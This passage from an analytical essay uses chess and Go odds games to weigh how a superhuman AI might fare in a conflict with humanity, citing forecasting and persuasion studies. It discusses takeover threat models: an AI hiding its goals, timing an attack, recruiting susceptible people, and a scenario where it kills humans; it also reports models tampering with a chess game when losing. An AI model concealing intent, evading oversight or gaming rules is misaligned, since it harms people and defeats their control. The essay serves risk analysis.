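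*Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2025) found a larger gap. Claude Opus 4.5 scored 0.227 on 300 market questions, compared with the 0.15 to 0.20 the paper gives as typical of superforecasters. The superforecasters answered different questions, so the comparison isn't direct. *Can LLMs Predict the Future?* (2026), reviewing earlier work, reports that better models have narrowed the gap with superforecasters but not closed it. The studies it cites for this claim are from 2025, and models have improved a great deal since.

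None of these results shows AI clearly ahead of the best human forecasters, so this part of Narayanan and Kapoor's prediction has held so far. But a tie doesn't support their explanation. AI scores should stop improving once they reach the superforecasters' level if that level is close to the limit of what anyone can know, but should keep improving if the limit is only human.

Even if AI only matched humans in forecasting accuracy, it could have an advantage in a conflict, because a program can make thousands of forecasts while a human team discusses one. *Foresight Arena* estimates that an agent can improve on the price in a busy market by only about 0.01 to 0.03 Brier points. Even an improvement that small could add up to a large advantage over thousands of separate decisions, but it would rarely decide a single large gamble.

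The evidence on persuasion is more favorable to AI. Salvi and colleagues (2025), in *On the conversational persuasiveness of GPT-4*, had 900 people debate online against either a person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had basic personal information about its opponent, it was more persuasive than human debaters 64% of the time, excluding ties. Schoenegger and colleagues (2025) compared Claude 3.5 Sonnet with people who could earn money by persuading others to choose certain quiz answers. The model succeeded about 8 percentage points more often. It was also better at persuading people to give wrong answers, which reduced the quiz takers' pay.

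The second result matters because Narayanan and Kapoor were writing about persuading people to act against their own interests. But losing part of a quiz bonus is very different from betraying an employer, and the human persuaders were ordinary paid participants, not experienced salespeople or politicians. Barak and Edelman are skeptical of large gains in persuasion, pointing out that even an intelligent adult has trouble talking a child out of a toy. Grace describes a possible future in which advertising gets much better but people soon become much more resistant to it.

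An AI could also choose its targets, so the average effect may not matter much. Suppose only one person in 10,000 would do something seriously harmful for an AI. An AI that talked to ten million people could find about 1,000 who would. It would also run a serious risk of exposure, since the other 9,999,000 could report it.

### How a real conflict would differ from a game

In chess, neither player can change the rules. When David Smerdon played Komodo, he couldn't unplug the engine and it couldn't restore its missing knight. In 2025 Palisade Research found that some language models tampered with the game when they were losing to a chess engine. A real conflict would also allow people to do things that chess forbids, such as disconnecting machines, freezing bank accounts or passing new laws. An AI would probably be better at finding loopholes in software, but people control most of the institutions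 that make and enforce rules.

Chess players also take turns, so an engine has to wait for the human to move, however fast it thinks. An AI in a real conflict could act many times before anyone reacted. In the Leela odds games, doubling the human's thinking time was worth roughly 125 Elo. An AI that thought 1,000 times faster would have about ten doublings, or 1,250 Elo at the same rate. The games cover only about five doublings, so applying the rate to ten is a guess, but it shows why speed could be a major advantage in hacking or financial trading. Speed would help much less in building a factory or testing a drug, which take time however fast anyone thinks.

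Secrecy could help the AI even more, because people might not know that a conflict had begun. One reply to titotal argues that a dangerous AI would hide its intentions until it was sure of winning, so the early discovery that titotal imagines would never happen. But developers can read an AI's messages, run copies of it and give it fake opportunities to misbehave. They can repeat the same test thousands of times, and the AI might not be able to tell a test from a real opportunity.

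An odds giver in chess starts a piece down and has to play at once, but an AI that avoided detection could wait to act until it had more resources. In the 2025 scenario *AI 2027*, Daniel Kokotajlo and colleagues describe an AI that helps people build a large robot economy and kills them only when it no longer needs them. By then it has little material disadvantage left to overcome. In the scenario's other ending, people discover the problem earlier and shut the AI down with the help of weaker models, much as titotal suggests. In a debate about the scenario, reported in Kalish's *Existential and/or Normal Technology*, Kapoor argued that AI's effects will take decades rather than months. Slower change would give people more time to notice a problem and the AI more time to gain trust.

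Waiting is also risky for the AI. Suppose it has a 3% chance of being caught each month. It then has a 48% chance of staying hidden for two years (0.97²⁴) and a 16% chance for five. Even if it stays hidden, its developers might replace or retrain it. Being able to choose when to act therefore helps an AI that can hide well, but one that expects to lose its chance may have to act while it is still far behind.

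Chess has no equivalent of new technology, because players can't invent pieces. Yudkowsky and Soares, quoted in Understanding AI, guess that a superintelligence might need less than a week to learn to design new forms of life from DNA. Understanding AI replies that living things are so complex that even the smartest designer would need slow experiments. *To what extent can humans forecast the impacts of superintelligent AGI?* notes that AlphaZero didn't find a secret way to win at chess. It mostly rediscovered openings that people had played for centuries, and it lost 24 of 1,200 games against Stockfish. Go gives some reason for more concern, because a program found the ring attack, which people had missed. New technology probably favors the smarter side, but much less if that side needs laboratories that its opponents control.

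Humanity would also be less unified than an odds receiver, who controls every piece on their side. It consists of rival countries, companies and individuals, some of whom might help the AI for their own reasons. Such divisions can be very useful to a weaker side, as in the Spanish conquest of Mexico and the alliances in Diplomacy. But division can also protect the defenders. Pizarro gained control of the Inca government by capturing one man, but an AI could not gain control of every country that way. AI systems may also have different goals and fail to cooperate with each other.

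The defenders might benefit most from having AI of their own. Understanding AI points out that an amateur can score about 50% against any chess program by running a second copy and playing its moves. It argues that the real comparison is between the best AI and people advised by the second-best. Barak and Edelman also compare AI with people who have AI tools, as does Grace. The odds games strongly support this approach, since an ordinary engine would prevent nearly all the mistakes Leela needs to win from far behind.

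Using AI for defense works only if the AI is on the defenders' side. A copy of a dangerous AI might have the same goals, and people who can't judge its advice couldn't protect themselves if it misled them. Using a different model could help. The first ring-attack program beat KataGo almost every time but seldom beat Leela Zero. Human players could adapt the attack to other programs, though, so using a different model protects better against a fixed plan than against an attacker who can change it.

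People start with an advantage because an AI needs electricity, chips and repairs that they provide, whereas chess pieces move for whoever is playing. titotal remarks that it would be hard to outthink a missile headed for a server farm. An AI that destroyed society too early would also destroy its own power supply. People's advantage would shrink as robots took over more physical work. People may also come to depend on AI for hospitals, banks and power grids, so shutting it down would do much more harm.

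Finally, neither side could practice the whole conflict. Leela's networks learned from hundreds of thousands of games that began with a missing piece, and Barak and Edelman note that a game program can return to an earlier position and try something else. Nobody can do this in the real world. An AI could practice parts of a takeover, such as breaking into copies of common software, and could learn about people from millions of conversations. But testing how the parts work together would risk discovery.

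Practice greatly helped players such as Jeffery Xiong against Leela, but humanity might not get the same chance to practice against an AI, because it might not survive a first loss. Small incidents in which people caught and stopped an AI could partly replace practice games if developers reported them and changed their methods.

### Which claims games can test

Game results can disprove claims about what always or never happens. The queen-odds results show that the smarter side doesn't win from every position, and Leela's blitz wins at the same handicap show that superhuman skill can sometimes make up for a missing queen.

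An AI can defeat people without being better than them at everything, contrary to a common claim. *Stockfish is not a chess superintelligence (and it doesn't need to be)* gives an example. In one position, White has extra rooks but no way to use them, and Black can draw by moving the king back and forth. A person can see this easily, but Stockfish evaluates the position as winning for White. Stockfish still beats everyone because people can rarely force such positions. The ring attack in Go was more dangerous to KataGo because opponents could steer the game toward it. A weakness in an AI therefore helps people defending against it only if they can find and exploit it.

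Chess is also evidence against the idea that people with AI will always be stronger than AI alone. Garry Kasparov promoted teams of people and computers from 1998, but *AI is Not Normal Technology* says the human had become useless by about 2013. Narayanan and Kapoor accept this for chess but deny that people will become useless in areas where speed matters less. More chess results can't settle that disagreement.

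Game results are even weaker evidence about how a conflict would begin. Lawfare lists three questions that Yudkowsky and Soares leave open: how hard it is to give AI the right goals, whether an AI with the wrong goals would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before the first superhuman system exists. Odds games are relevant only to the part of the second question that concerns winning from a disadvantage. Leela's developers trained it to win and removed its queen. Neither fact helps to predict whether an AI would try to take power, or how much power people would already have given it.
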